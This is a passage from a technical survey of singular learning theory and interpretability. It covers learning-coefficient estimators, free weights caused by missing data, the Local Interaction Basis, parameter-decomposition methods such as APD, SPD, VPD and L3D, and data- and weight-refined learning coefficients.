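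The bound is much weaker for language models because they have so many outputs. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, roughly 140,000 token positions could in principle constrain 6.9 billion weights. The bound also limits only curvature, and the loss can still change along a direction without curvature.

Shirodkar (2026), in *Measuring Dead Directions*, looks for singular directions in trained networks. When there are fewer examples than units in a layer, the lowest part of the Fisher matrix's spectrum mixes directions the sample fails to constrain with directions that are flat by symmetry. Shirodkar therefore constructs candidate directions from each layer's activations and gradients instead of searching among the smallest eigenvalues. Distinguishing a gap in the sample from a gap in the distribution still requires more inputs, which eventually constrain the directions that were free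 only because of the sample.

### Estimates change gradually with frequency

The usual estimator has no sharp jump at zero frequency. Suppose the loss near w∗ is quadratic, with curvatures hᵢ along perpendicular directions uᵢ:

L(w) = L(w∗) + ½ Σ hᵢuᵢ².

Under the sampler's distribution, each uᵢ is then Gaussian with variance 1/(nβhᵢ + γ). The average rise in loss is half the sum of hᵢ times this variance. Multiplying by nβ gives

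estimated λ = ½ Σ nβhᵢ / (nβhᵢ + γ).

A direction with large curvature contributes nearly its exact value of 1/2, and a completely flat direction contributes nothing. The contribution is half its exact value when hᵢ = γ/(nβ).

If a direction affects the output only when a certain feature is present, its curvature is h = pκ, where p is the feature's frequency and κ is the average curvature on inputs containing it. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) uses nβ = 10 and γ = 300 in experiments on Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion weights. With these settings, a direction with h = 30 contributes half its exact value. The table takes κ = 100 and compares nβ = 10 with nβ = 72,400, the value that the original choice β = 1/log n gives for a million examples. Both columns of estimates use γ = 300.

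| Frequency of the feature | Curvature h | Exact contribution | Estimate with nβ = 10 | Estimate with nβ = 72,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 100 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.00017 | 0.35 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0000017 | 0.012 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With nβ = 10, even a feature that appears in 1% of inputs is hard to distinguish from one that never appears. The table uses average frequencies, but a real sample of a million inputs has a 37% chance of not containing a one-in-a-million feature, and the estimate is then exactly zero.

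Watanabe's theorem allows β to be any constant divided by log n, as Chen and Murfet point out, so nβ has to grow with the sample size. If a researcher instead keeps nβ at 10, collecting more data will not bring the estimate closer to the exact coefficient.

The gradual behaviour does, however, reflect how a Bayesian learner's complexity penalty grows with the number of examples. For one weight with a Gaussian prior of precision γ and curvature h, the free energy after n examples includes a complexity penalty of ½ log(1 + nh/γ). This penalty is close to zero while nh is much smaller than γ, and grows as ½ log n once nh is much larger. Its derivative with respect to log n is ½ nh/(nh + γ), which is the estimator's formula with β = 1. The penalty for a rare feature's weight therefore stays near zero until the learner has seen the feature often enough to learn something about that weight. The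 exact coefficient is the limit of this derivative as n goes to infinity.

Some evidence suggests that curvature scales with frequency in language models. *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) compares curvature across the parts of GPT-2 and LLaMA models. In the embedding layer, which stores the vectors for individual tokens, it attributes the wide spread of small curvature values to rare tokens and the large values to frequent ones. The paper presents this as a likely explanation but does not measure it separately.

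### A coefficient at a finite loss scale

Bushnaq and colleagues reach a similar idea from the volume definition. The exact coefficient uses the limit ε → 0, but a network after finite training computes some function plus noise, and they do not want to distinguish weights that differ only by that noise. So they skip the limit and define

λ(ε) = d log V(ε) / d log ε,

the local slope of the volume on logarithmic axes. Twice this quantity, computed with the behavioural loss, is their effective parameter count at scale ε.

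The paper's example is a single weight with loss L(w) = c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. Both terms equal c⁴ when w² = c², so the behaviour changes at a loss of order c⁴. Well above that level, the quartic term dominates, the low-loss interval has length 2ε^(1/4), and λ(ε) is about 1/4. Well below it, the quadratic term dominates, the length is 2√ε/c, and λ(ε) is about 1/2. At ε = 2c⁴, λ(ε) is exactly 1/3. The paper gives the crossover as c^(1/4), which appears to be a slip. For c = 0.1, the correct scale is about 0.0001, whereas c^(1/4) is 0.56.

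A rare feature can supply the small quadratic term. If c² is one in a million, the loss must fall to about 10⁻¹² before the quadratic term matters. The two-weight model has no quartic term, so the radius R of the ball around w∗ sets this threshold instead. The direction of w₂ looks flat as long as ε is well above ½s₂R². The localisation strength γ has the same effect in the estimator, since it confines a flat weight to a distance of about 1/√γ from w∗.

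Computing any coefficient at a finite scale requires choosing the scale. Bushnaq and colleagues call this choice an open problem and suggest that it should depend on the question being asked. For example, for several networks trained on the same task from different random seeds, they propose a cutoff comparable to the variation between the networks.

### Modes of sequence data

Chen and Murfet ask which patterns in text are strong enough to affect an estimate. Let x be a sequence of k tokens and y the l tokens that follow it. Their construction amounts to forming a matrix with a row for each y, a column for each x, and entries

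√q(x) · q(y|x).

A singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of terms, each made of a pattern over inputs, a pattern over continuations and a singular value that gives the term's strength. The paper calls each term a mode. The squares of the singular values add up to the average over x of Σ_y q(y|x)², which is at most 1.

The simplest mode is an exclusive word pair, in which x is always followed by y and y never follows anything else. The column for x then has one nonzero entry, √q(x), which is also the only nonzero entry in the row for y, so the mode's singular value is √q(x). Because y always follows x, q(x) is also the probability of the pair. An exclusive pair that occurs once in a million sequences therefore has a singular value of 0.001.

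Several contexts may also share one continuation, y, that never follows any other context. The row for y then contains √q(x) for each of those contexts, and its length is the square root of their total probability, √q(y). Chen and Murfet's lemma also multiplies by the square root of the number of contexts. This extra factor cannot be right in general, because 100 such contexts with a total probability of 0.1 would then have a singular value above 3.

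They also computed modes from the Pile, a large text dataset. In one of these, a closing bracket follows two-token contexts such as an opening bracket and a Roman numeral. In another, "to" follows phrases such as "in order" and "in response". The calculation left out the weighting by √q(x), so the singular values do not measure how often contexts occur. About 500 distinct contexts would produce the bracket mode's value of 22.45 (22.45² ≈ 504), however often each occurs.

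To simplify a distribution, Chen and Murfet order the modes by singular value and keep those up to a cutoff χ. Dropping the other modes can leave negative probabilities, so they choose the valid conditional distribution that uses only the retained modes and is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. They call this the effective true distribution.

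Truncation changes what follows each input but leaves the input distribution q(x) unchanged. The behavioural loss depends on the data only through q(x), so it is the same for the original and effective distributions. Truncation can therefore affect the training-loss coefficient, but it cannot create the flatness that comes from absent inputs.

### What the theorem bounds

Chen and Murfet's main theorem compares two estimates at the same w∗, one using the original distribution and one using the effective distribution. It requires two kinds of insensitivity throughout the region that the sampler visits:

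- The gradients of the two population losses differ by less than a constant A (gradient insensitivity).
- The two population losses themselves differ by less than a constant D (log-probability insensitivity).

They support the gradient condition by arguing that a network with limited capacity cannot memorise every rare word pair, and that networks tend to learn coarse distinctions before fine ones. If a network cannot yet learn a pattern, removing the pattern should hardly change its gradient. For the loss condition, they give a rough calculation that treats all the discarded modes as exclusive pairs. With a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens and one bit of entropy per token, they find the condition plausible for next-token prediction when the context is longer than 33 tokens.

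The proof runs two samplers from the same starting point with the same random noise, one on each distribution. At every step the difference in gradients can push them apart by up to ηnβA/2, where η is the step size, while the pull toward w∗ brings them together. Let M be a bound on how fast the gradient changes, which is also a bound on the magnitude of the curvature. If nβM is less than γ, the pull wins, and the distance between the samplers stays below A/(γ/(nβ) − M). With Q as a bound on the slope of the loss, the two estimates then differ by less than

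nβQA / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβD

with high probability, apart from small terms and assuming a constant step size.

For the Pythia-6.9B settings, γ/(nβ) is 30. Chen and Murfet consider Q < 10 reasonable, based on gradient norms reported for models with 7 and 70 billion weights. If M were 15, the bound would be about 6.7A + 20D. It would stay below 1 if, for example, A were below 0.075 and D below 0.025.

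The requirement on D applies to all the discarded patterns together. One pair with a probability of one in a million changes the average loss by only about 0.00001, even if its log probability changes by 10. But 10,000 such pairs make up 1% of the data and could change the loss by 0.1, which adds 2 to the bound. Text has many rare patterns, so they can matter as a group even if each has a small singular value.

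### Testing the assumptions

The condition M < 30 is restrictive. In the quadratic case, a direction with curvature 30 contributes half its exact value to the estimate. If every curvature is below 30, every direction contributes less than half its exact value, so the total estimate is less than half the exact coefficient. The theorem then guarantees insensitivity to small modes partly because the pull toward w∗ outweighs the loss in every direction.

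Chen and Murfet found no curvature measurements for large transformers. The closest figure they cite is for a ResNet with 270,000 weights, whose largest eigenvalue is about 150. They suggest halving nβ and doubling γ, which would raise the limit to 120. They acknowledge that the assumption would be unrealistic if the true value were orders of magnitude higher.

Later measurements suggest that it can be. *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) estimated Hessian eigenvalues for a 70-billion-weight Llama model trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1. On WikiText they ranged from about −82,000 to 21,000, which in magnitude are about 2,700 and 700 times the limit for Pythia-6.9B. These estimates come from only ten iterations of an approximate method on part of the data. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) also found very large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's open-weight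 model with 120 billion weights. Its tests on the much smaller Pythia-160M show that such measurements are sensitive to the numerical step, since isolated large eigenvalues appeared when the step was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but not when it was 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻².

The learning rate does not give a usable limit on the curvature either. Under plain gradient descent, the largest curvature tends to rise until it reaches about 2 divided by the learning rate. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) explains that with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, this limit applies to the curvature after Adam has rescaled each weight. The theorem needs the curvature before rescaling. The paper also reports that curvature, measured with a proxy that takes less compute, keeps rising during the training of OLMo-2 models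 with up to 7 billion weights.

These results make M < 30 doubtful, but the theorem's assumption is stronger than necessary. The proof uses only the magnitude of the curvature, so it treats all curvature as driving the two samplers apart, although positive curvature brings them together. For a quadratic loss with curvature h, each step multiplies the gap between the samplers by 1 − (η/2)(nβh + γ). With η = 10⁻⁴, the larger of the step sizes that Chen and Murfet list, the gap shrinks for every positive h up to about 4,000, where the sampler itself becomes unstable. Below that limit, the gap grows only if h is below −30.

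It therefore matters whether Pythia-6.9B has strong negative curvature. Granziol found that in Pythia-12B, a larger model from the same family, the negative eigenvalues disappeared when the calculation used more of the model's training data, but remained on a different text dataset. This is mildly encouraging for estimates made on the training distribution, and a reason for caution about estimates on other data.

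Other assumptions remain untested. Chen and Murfet did not measure A or D for any network or compare estimates on original and truncated data. Their proof needs large batches, which they call a weakness because the sampler uses small ones in practice. They also report sampling runs of 100 steps. If a run starts at w∗, the average squared displacement of a nearly flat weight over those steps is 68% of its long-run value with a step size of 10⁻⁴, and 14% with 10⁻⁵. Short runs therefore make rare features look even more like absent ones than the table shows.

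### Inverse temperature as a resolution setting

Chen and Murfet conclude that β controls how fine a pattern an estimate can detect. The bound on the difference between the two estimates grows with β, so keeping the bound small at a higher β requires smaller A and D, which means retaining more modes.

The quadratic formula makes this concrete. A feature's direction contributes half its exact value when its frequency is

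p = γ/(nβκ).

With κ = 100 and γ = 300, the lowest detectable frequency is 30% at nβ = 10 and 0.3% at nβ = 1,000. If the feature is the first word of an exclusive pair, the corresponding singular values are 0.55 and 0.055. If the curvatures form a sloppy spectrum, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in nβ makes about the same number of new directions detectable, so no single setting of nβ is natural.

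This gives a way to tell rare features from absent ones. As long as a direction is weakly curved, its contribution grows in proportion to nβ, but a direction that no input in the sample affects contributes zero at every value of nβ. In practice the increase may be too small to see against sampling noise and the contributions of the other weights. One can also raise p itself by computing the estimate on data in which the feature is common, which is one use of the data-refined LLC.

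## The view that free weights should be removed before a network is interpreted

Free weights make it harder to work out a network's algorithm from its weights. In the two-weight model, w₂ keeps whatever value it had before training, say 0.7. An explanation that gives this 0.7 a role describes an accident of the starting weights, because w₂ would have a different value in a second training run. Bushnaq and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argue that researchers should rewrite a network in a form that does not depend on such weights before interpreting it.

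### The case for removal

Researchers already remove the freedom that comes from known symmetries, for example by studying only the product of an attention head's output and value matrices. Singular learning theory predicts that training favours solutions with a low learning coefficient, which is a reason to expect more freedom that nobody has catalogued. Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that a description without free weights would need only as many numbers as their effective parameter count at the chosen loss scale. For the two-weight model, that description needs one number, w₁ = 3.

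They also show that removing free weights can simplify a network's connections. Suppose x₂ = 2x₁ on every input. Then w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ equals (w₁ + 2w₂)x₁, so we can replace w₁ with w₁ + 2w₂ and set w₂ to zero without changing any output. In a larger network, each such relation among a layer's activations lets us set one weight to zero for each unit in the next layer.

A similar construction covers ReLUs that switch on and off together, and removes one connection for each extra free direction. The published version of this step has a gap, because it applies the ReLU to transformed units, whose values can be negative on inputs where the original units are active. The step works if the transformed units are multiplied by the original on-off pattern instead, but the rewritten network is then no longer an ordinary ReLU network.

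### Linear relations among activations

The main result concerns activations that are linearly dependent over the dataset. Let f_j(x) be the activation of unit j in some layer on input x, and let W_ij be the weight from that unit to unit i of the next layer. The preactivation of unit i, its value before the activation function, is p_i = Σ_j W_ij f_j. An output y_k depends on W_ij only through p_i, so the chain rule gives

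∂y_k/∂W_ij = (∂y_k/∂p_i) · f_j(x).

The Jacobian entries ∂y_k/∂p_i measure how sensitive the outputs are to the next layer's preactivations. Each weight gradient is one of these entries times an activation. The Hessian of the behavioural loss is built from these gradients, so the loss has no curvature in any direction perpendicular to all of them.

Suppose the activations satisfy a linear relation, Σ_j c_j f_j(x) = 0, on every input in the dataset. If we add t·c_j to each incoming weight W_ij of a unit i in the next layer, its preactivation p_i changes by t Σ_j c_j f_j(x) = 0, so the network's output on these inputs stays the same however large t is. We can do this separately for each unit in the next layer, so each independent relation gives one free direction per unit. Inputs that span r of d dimensions satisfy d − r independent relations, which with h hidden units gives the h(d − r) free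 directions counted earlier.

### Dependent gradients and synchronised ReLUs

The other factor in the gradient, the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the next layer's preactivations, can also be linearly dependent. If some combination of those preactivations never affects the outputs to first order, the loss has zero curvature in one direction for each unit in the current layer. These directions may not be fully flat, because the Jacobian can change as the weights move. This happens in the model f(x) = a·b·x at a = b = 0.

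The remaining source is ReLUs that fire on the same inputs. A block of k such units has up to k² free directions, for the same reason that k always-active units do. Bushnaq and colleagues extend this to attention heads. If two heads attend to the same positions on all the data, they share an additional 2m² free directions, where m is the width of a head. For heads of width 128, that is 32,768 directions.

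### Structure in the network or in the data

Bushnaq and colleagues present all three sources as "internal structures" and suggest that a layer with fewer independent variables has a lower effective parameter count. This is a natural reading for a hidden layer, because a network that has learned to compress an image into ten quantities will have activations that span few dimensions.

But their procedure for simplifying connections starts at the input layer, where f_j(x) is x_j. The matrix whose rank they use there is the second-moment matrix of the inputs, which doesn't depend on the weights. Its rank is therefore the same before and after training, even if the labels are shuffled.

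Hidden layers can inherit linear relations from the data. In the linear network with 50 hidden units and 10 outputs, inputs that span 20 dimensions produce hidden activations that span at most 20. This leaves at least 30 independent linear relations among the hidden units, whatever the first-layer weights are. Each relation frees one weight per output, so at least 300 of the 500 second-layer weights are free. ReLUs usually break inherited relations, because nonlinear functions of 20 numbers can span many more than 20 dimensions. A linear relation among hidden units in a ReLU network with plenty of varied data is therefore better evidence of structure in the weights than it would be in a linear network.

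The freedom is also more robust when it comes from a relation among inputs, because that relation holds everywhere in weight space. A relation among hidden activations may hold only for the current values of the earlier weights, and changing those weights can break it. The argument is therefore most exact in the input layer, although applying it there teaches us the least about the network.

Removing free weights is still reasonable when the goal is to describe what a network does on a given dataset, because those weights never affect the output on that data, whatever made them free. Treating the effective parameter count as a measure of internal structure is a problem, because the count doesn't separate the network's contribution from the data's. Removal also makes the description unreliable on other inputs, a worry that Bushnaq and colleagues answer by appealing to weight decay.

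### The interaction basis

To remove these freedoms in practice, Bushnaq and colleagues propose describing each layer in new coordinates, called the interaction basis. They assume that activations are statistically independent of Jacobians and that different layers are independent of each other. Under these assumptions, which they acknowledge are strong, the Hessian splits into two small matrices per layer, one built from activations and the other from gradients.

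Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, developed and tested a cheaper version, LIB, that uses gradients of the next layer instead of the final output. It starts at the output layer, where it only rotates the activations into their principal components, and works backwards. In each earlier layer, it does the following:

1. Centre the activations over the dataset and rotate them into their principal components.
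2. Drop the components that do not vary, and rescale the others to have variance 1.
3. Compute the derivatives of the next layer's features with respect to these components on every input, and rotate again so that the new axes are the singular vectors of all these derivatives stacked together.
4. Drop the directions that have no effect on the next layer, and multiply each remaining one by its singular value, so that its size reflects its importance.

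In the two-weight model with mean-zero inputs, step 2 drops x₂, along with its weight of 0.7, and rescales x₁ to x₁/√s₁. The derivative of the output with respect to this coordinate is 3√s₁, and multiplying the coordinate by it gives a single feature, 3x₁, which feeds into the output with weight 1. If we apply the same steps to data where x₂ also varies, we again get one feature, but it is 3x₁ + 0.7x₂, so the basis describes a network on a particular dataset.

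The method has the invariance that motivated it. Applying any invertible linear map to a layer, and undoing it in the next layer's weights, leaves the final basis unchanged up to sign, unless some eigenvalues coincide. In a deep linear network, the local version reduces every layer to independent one-to-one connections.

### Tests of the Local Interaction Basis

If removing irrelevant directions exposes the computation, the new features should be easier to interpret and have fewer connections that matter. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues compared LIB with plain principal component analysis (PCA), which does not use information from later layers. They measured the strength of each connection, then deleted connections, starting with the weakest, until performance fell below a threshold.

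Their first test used five small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, which networks usually do by combining a few sine waves of different frequencies. In the layer between attention and the fully connected (MLP) block, they counted 14 apparently irrelevant features in the five networks' PCA bases and 3 in the LIB bases. LIB needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP block in only three. LIB's features were not consistently purer. The two methods had the same number of leading features dominated by a single frequency in three networks, PCA had slightly more in one, and LIB had 13 to PCA's 5 in the last.

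LIB did better on five small image classifiers trained on CIFAR10, each with two hidden layers of 60 ReLUs and about 47% accuracy. It needed fewer connections than PCA in every layer of every network, and about 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. It also isolated a single direction that separates animals from vehicles. In the final layer, this direction scored 0.932 on a standard classification measure (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance), compared with 0.946 for the full network. When the researchers replaced its value on each image with the average for the correct category, overall accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that they had identified its role.

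The method largely failed on language models. In GPT2-small, which has 85 million weights by the paper's count, the first four LIB directions tracked a token's position in the text, and position explained about 97% of their variance. The researchers could not make much sense of most other LIB directions they examined, and the PCA directions were about as interpretable as the LIB ones. They could delete 80 to 95% of the connections in either basis while raising the loss by less than 0.1, and LIB had only a slight, noisy advantage. In TinyStories-1M, a model with one million weights trained on children's stories, LIB was consistently sparser than PCA in the attention and MLP layers, but the researchers thought that even an improvement of that size in GPT2-small would be too small to be useful.

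They also looked for modules, groups of features that interact mainly with each other. Bushnaq and colleagues had argued that networks with separate modules should tend to have a lower learning coefficient, because free directions in different modules cannot interfere with each other. In the addition networks, the search separated the frequencies well in one hand-picked example but not reliably. It found no modular structure in the language models.

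The researchers attribute the negative result to LIB allowing at most one feature per dimension of a layer. Language models probably represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition), in which case no rotation of the axes can give every feature its own coordinate. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. If it is right, the negative result concerns the choice of basis more than the removal of free weights. The result still suggests that free weights were not the main obstacle to understanding these models, since most of the difficulty remained after directions with no variance or no influence were removed.

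### Directions that are flat on only some inputs

The interaction basis averages over the whole dataset, so it cannot use information about which inputs depend on which weights. Suppose x₂ does occur in the two-weight model, but never on the same input as x₁. Neither weight is free over the whole dataset, but w₂ is free on inputs with x₁, and w₁ is free on inputs with x₂. This contrast separates the model into two parts that do different jobs. In 2025, several of the same researchers began using such contrasts to find mechanisms, which they define as the separate pieces of computation that make up a network's algorithm.

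In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. They suppose that a single direction in weight space carries this fact, even if the weights involved are spread over several layers. Moving the weights along this direction changes the output on inputs where the network uses the fact. On other inputs, removing that part of the weights should have no effect.

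Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), writes the full vector of weights as a sum of components, each as large as the network itself, and trains the components with three losses:

- The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components.
- The minimality loss uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters on each input, keeps only the k most important ones, and compares the resulting output with the original.
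- The simplicity loss adds up a power below 1 of the singular values of each active component's matrices, which favours components with low rank that occupy few layers.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One was the toy model of superposition, which compresses several rarely active features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them. Another computed 100 simple nonlinear functions with 50 neurons, and a third spread those neurons over two layers. They reported that APD found the expected mechanisms in each network, up to a small error.

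### From APD to language models

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, describe several weaknesses of APD. Storing many components the size of the network takes too much memory for large models. APD works only within a narrow range of settings, and the user has to guess k in advance. Gradients can be a poor guide to what happens when a component is removed. In the toy model of superposition, the components were about 0.9 times their correct size, and APD failed when the researchers inserted an identity matrix into that model. In the 50-neuron model, APD split the output matrix into about 100 parts, where the researchers now think there is a single mechanism of rank 50.

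Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. For each input, a small trained function predicts each subcomponent's causal importance g, a number between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and trains the result to reproduce the original output, while a penalty pushes g towards zero. It must therefore be possible to remove a subcomponent with g = 0, partly or fully, along with any other unimportant ones, without changing the output. This is a stronger requirement than zero curvature at the trained weights, because it covers a whole region of weight space.

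SPD recovered the directions in the toy model of superposition with cosine similarities of 1.000 and sizes within about 1% of the correct values, both for 5 features in 2 dimensions and for 40 features in 10. It also worked on the version with the identity matrix and on a three-layer network with 51 neurons and 102 functions. But these are toy models, and the researchers used their knowledge of the right answer to group subcomponents into larger mechanisms by hand. The result also depends on the strength of the importance penalty. If the penalty is too weak, many subcomponents activate for one feature, and if it is too strong, the importance values shrink and the outputs become inaccurate.

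In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied VPD, a successor to SPD, to a complete language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights. The main change from SPD is that VPD also searches for the combination of removals that damages the output most, rather than only sampling random ones. It split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use, with an average of 205 active at each position in the text. Many of them activated on recognisable kinds of text, and the team used the decomposition to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

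The accuracy depends heavily on how the removals are chosen. When unimportant subcomponents were scaled down at random, the loss rose from the original model's 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after 27% of its training, by the paper's measure. When the removals were chosen by 20 steps of adversarial search, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output was 0.83, and with 160 steps it was 25. Directions that look unimportant on an input are therefore nearly flat for random removals, but some combinations of them are far from flat. The paper argues that complete robustness to adversarial removal would not necessarily be desirable, so it is unclear how much of this sensitivity is a failure.

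### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey look for the same contrasts with a different method, L3D, in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. L3D reconstructs gradients for individual samples, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, and does not divide up the weights.

The behavioural loss has zero gradient at the trained weights, so L3D compares the output on each sample with the output on another randomly chosen sample. The gradient g of this difference shows which weights could move the first output towards or away from the second. L3D learns a set of directions in weight space, called subnetworks, and two matrices. V_in converts a gradient into an amount of each subnetwork, and V_out converts these amounts back. Only the largest amounts in each batch survive, and training minimises the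 relative error

‖g − V_out Λ V_in g‖ / ‖g‖,

where Λ sets the other amounts to zero. With a squared loss, g is a combination of the same weight gradients that appear in the Hessian of the behavioural loss. The Hessian adds them up over all inputs, whereas L3D keeps the inputs separate.

On the toy model of superposition with 5 features, L3D found one subnetwork per feature, with a reconstruction error of 19%. For a model that computes linear combinations of 10 inputs, the error was 6.4%, and the coefficients recovered from the subnetworks matched the true ones with an r² of 0.92. The error was 32% for a deeper network that squares each of 5 inputs. Chrisman and her co-authors attribute much of that error to a setting that allowed fewer than one subnetwork per sample on average. In these models, moving the weights along a subnetwork mainly affected the outputs it was supposed to control.

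The tests on realistic models were preliminary. L3D decomposed one attention block of TinyStories-8M into 100 subnetworks with an error of 40%, and most of the subnetworks seemed to correspond to recognisable patterns such as common phrases. For one block of the image classifier MobileNet, the error was lower, at 23%, but many subnetworks were harder to interpret and 40% were never used. Chrisman and colleagues also note that L3D relies on gradients at the trained weights staying informative further from those weights. They are also unsure whether such a decomposition should include a circuit that every output uses.

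### Weights that no input exercises

All these methods identify a mechanism by comparing inputs that need it with inputs that don't. If x₂ is always 0, w₂ is free on every input, so the methods cannot make this comparison. We can work out what happens to the value 0.7 from each method's objective.

In L3D, the gradient with respect to w₂ is zero for every pair of samples. Including w₂ in a subnetwork would only add error to the reconstruction, so training pushes the subnetwork's w₂ entry to zero. The subnetworks don't have to add up to the original weights, so 0.7 does not appear in the description, just as it does not appear in the interaction basis.

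In APD, the components must add up to (3, 0.7), so they must include the 0.7. A component (3, 0.7) gives the same output as (3, 0) on all the data, but its singular value is 3.08 instead of 3, so its simplicity loss is higher. This loss counts only active components, so the solution with the lowest loss puts the 0.7 in a separate component that is never active. The same holds for larger matrices, because removing the part that acts on input dimensions missing from the data never increases a singular value.

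SPD has no such preference. A subcomponent (3, 0.7) has importance 1 whenever x₁ matters. Splitting it into (3, 0) and (0, 0.7) gives importances of 1 and 0, so the total importance and every other term in the objective stay the same. The free part of a matrix can attach to any subcomponent as long as the subcomponents still sum to the matrix. Someone examining (3, 0.7) might conclude that the network processes x₁ and x₂ with one mechanism, although it never learned anything about x₂.

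VPD does not settle the question either. For each matrix, it keeps a remainder, which is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents, and defines its importance as zero. The remainder could hold free weights, but a penalty keeps it small, so they may end up in unused subcomponents or attached to active ones. The clearest real example of weights freed by missing inputs is the input vectors of absent tokens. It doesn't arise here because the 67-million-weight model uses the same vectors for input and output, and the decomposition leaves them out.

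For SPD and VPD, a researcher could remove the ambiguity by projecting each subcomponent's input direction onto the space that the activations span. This would not change any output on the data, and the discarded parts would add up to exactly the free part of the matrix, which the researcher could store separately.

A subcomponent can have low importance without being a free weight. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues count a subcomponent as unused if its average importance is at most one in a million, so a mechanism that is essential at one position in two million would also count as unused. A subcomponent can also respond to an input but have low importance because later layers cancel its effect. Their separate measure of how strongly the incoming activations align with a subcomponent can help distinguish these cases. It is zero on every input for a weight that the data never exercise, but not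 for one whose effect later layers cancel.

The argument for looking for mechanisms in weight space is that gradient descent stores them there. It stored nothing in w₂, because w₂ had no gradient on the training data. But researchers often interpret a network using only a small part of its training data. LIB's derivatives for GPT2-small came from 500 text sequences, and L3D used 10,000 texts of 16 tokens each for TinyStories-8M. A weight that is free on such a sample may have received many gradients in training and may store something the network learned, in which case removing it would discard part of the algorithm.

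## The view that flatness should be measured against a chosen set of data

Bushnaq and colleagues aim to remove freedom in the weights before interpreting a network, even when that freedom comes from the data. Daniel Murfet, George Wang, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues at the research organisation Timaeus want a measure of flatness to depend on the data. They expect patterns in the data to determine a network's internal structure, so they choose datasets deliberately and study how the measured flatness changes between them.

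### Why dependence on the data could be the signal

The group's position paper, *You Are What You Eat*, starts from the fact that two networks can do equally well on the training data while computing their answers differently. They may then behave differently on new inputs in ways that tests on familiar inputs will not reveal. The main methods for aligning language models, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, work by changing the data and change the network's internal computation only indirectly. Anyone who relies on these methods therefore needs to know how patterns in data become structure in a network.

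According to the paper, patterns in the data shape the loss landscape, the landscape shapes the course of training, and training produces the internal structure that determines how the network generalises. It is hard to leave the landscape out of this account, because the data affects training only through the loss and its gradients. If a network has developed a mechanism for some pattern in text, disturbing the mechanism's weights should raise the loss on text that contains the pattern and have little effect elsewhere. We could not learn what the mechanism is for from a measure of flatness that did not depend on the data. This is a strong argument, and the decomposition methods of Bushnaq and colleagues use the same idea when they compare inputs that need a mechanism with inputs that don't.

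Singular learning theory gives one precise example of data selecting between solutions. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.001 higher than an accurate one, but an LLC lower by 10. By the free energy formula, the Bayesian posterior favours the simple solution as long as n/log n is below 10/0.001 = 10,000, or up to about 117,000 examples if we ignore smaller terms. *You Are What You Eat* warns that the simple solution could be a misaligned shortcut, even if the data specifies the right behaviour in the limit. In an experiment the paper describes, transformers trained to do linear regression on examples in their input first approached a general solution with a lower estimated LLC, then moved to a memorising solution with a higher one. The formula predicts this order if training steps play the role of examples.

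### Refined learning coefficients

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland et al., 2024) introduced two variants of the LLC. The data-refined LLC replaces the training distribution q with a chosen distribution q′. The weight-refined LLC varies only some weights, such as those of one attention head, and holds the others at their trained values.

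The two refinements can be combined. Write the trained weights as w∗ = (u∗, v∗), where v∗ contains the weights of the chosen component, and let L′ be the loss on q′. Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings v near v∗ for which L′(u∗, v) exceeds L′(u∗, v∗) by less than ε. The refined coefficient is the limit of

log₂[V(ε)/V(ε/2)]

as ε goes to zero. It is the number of bits needed to halve a small error by adjusting that component alone.

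To estimate it, the sampler moves only v and uses data from q′ both for its steps and for the average loss:

estimated λ = nβ × (average of L′ₙ(u∗, v) over the samples − L′ₙ(u∗, v∗)).

In the two-weight model with w∗ = (3, 0), the coefficient refined to w₂ is 0 on data where x₂ is always 0, and 1/2 on data where x₂ varies. The coefficient refined to w₁ is 1/2 on both datasets. Here the components' coefficients add up to the coefficient of the whole model, but they don't always. For example, if f(x) = a·b·x has target x and a = b = 1, the coefficient is 1/2 for each factor by itself and also 1/2 for the pair, because raising one factor and lowering the other can keep their product the same.

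### When the trained weights are not at a minimum

The definition requires v∗ to be a local minimum of the loss on the chosen data, but training does not guarantee this. In the earlier example, training left w₂ at 0.7. Those weights are not a local minimum of the loss on data where x₂ varies, so the refined coefficient is undefined there.

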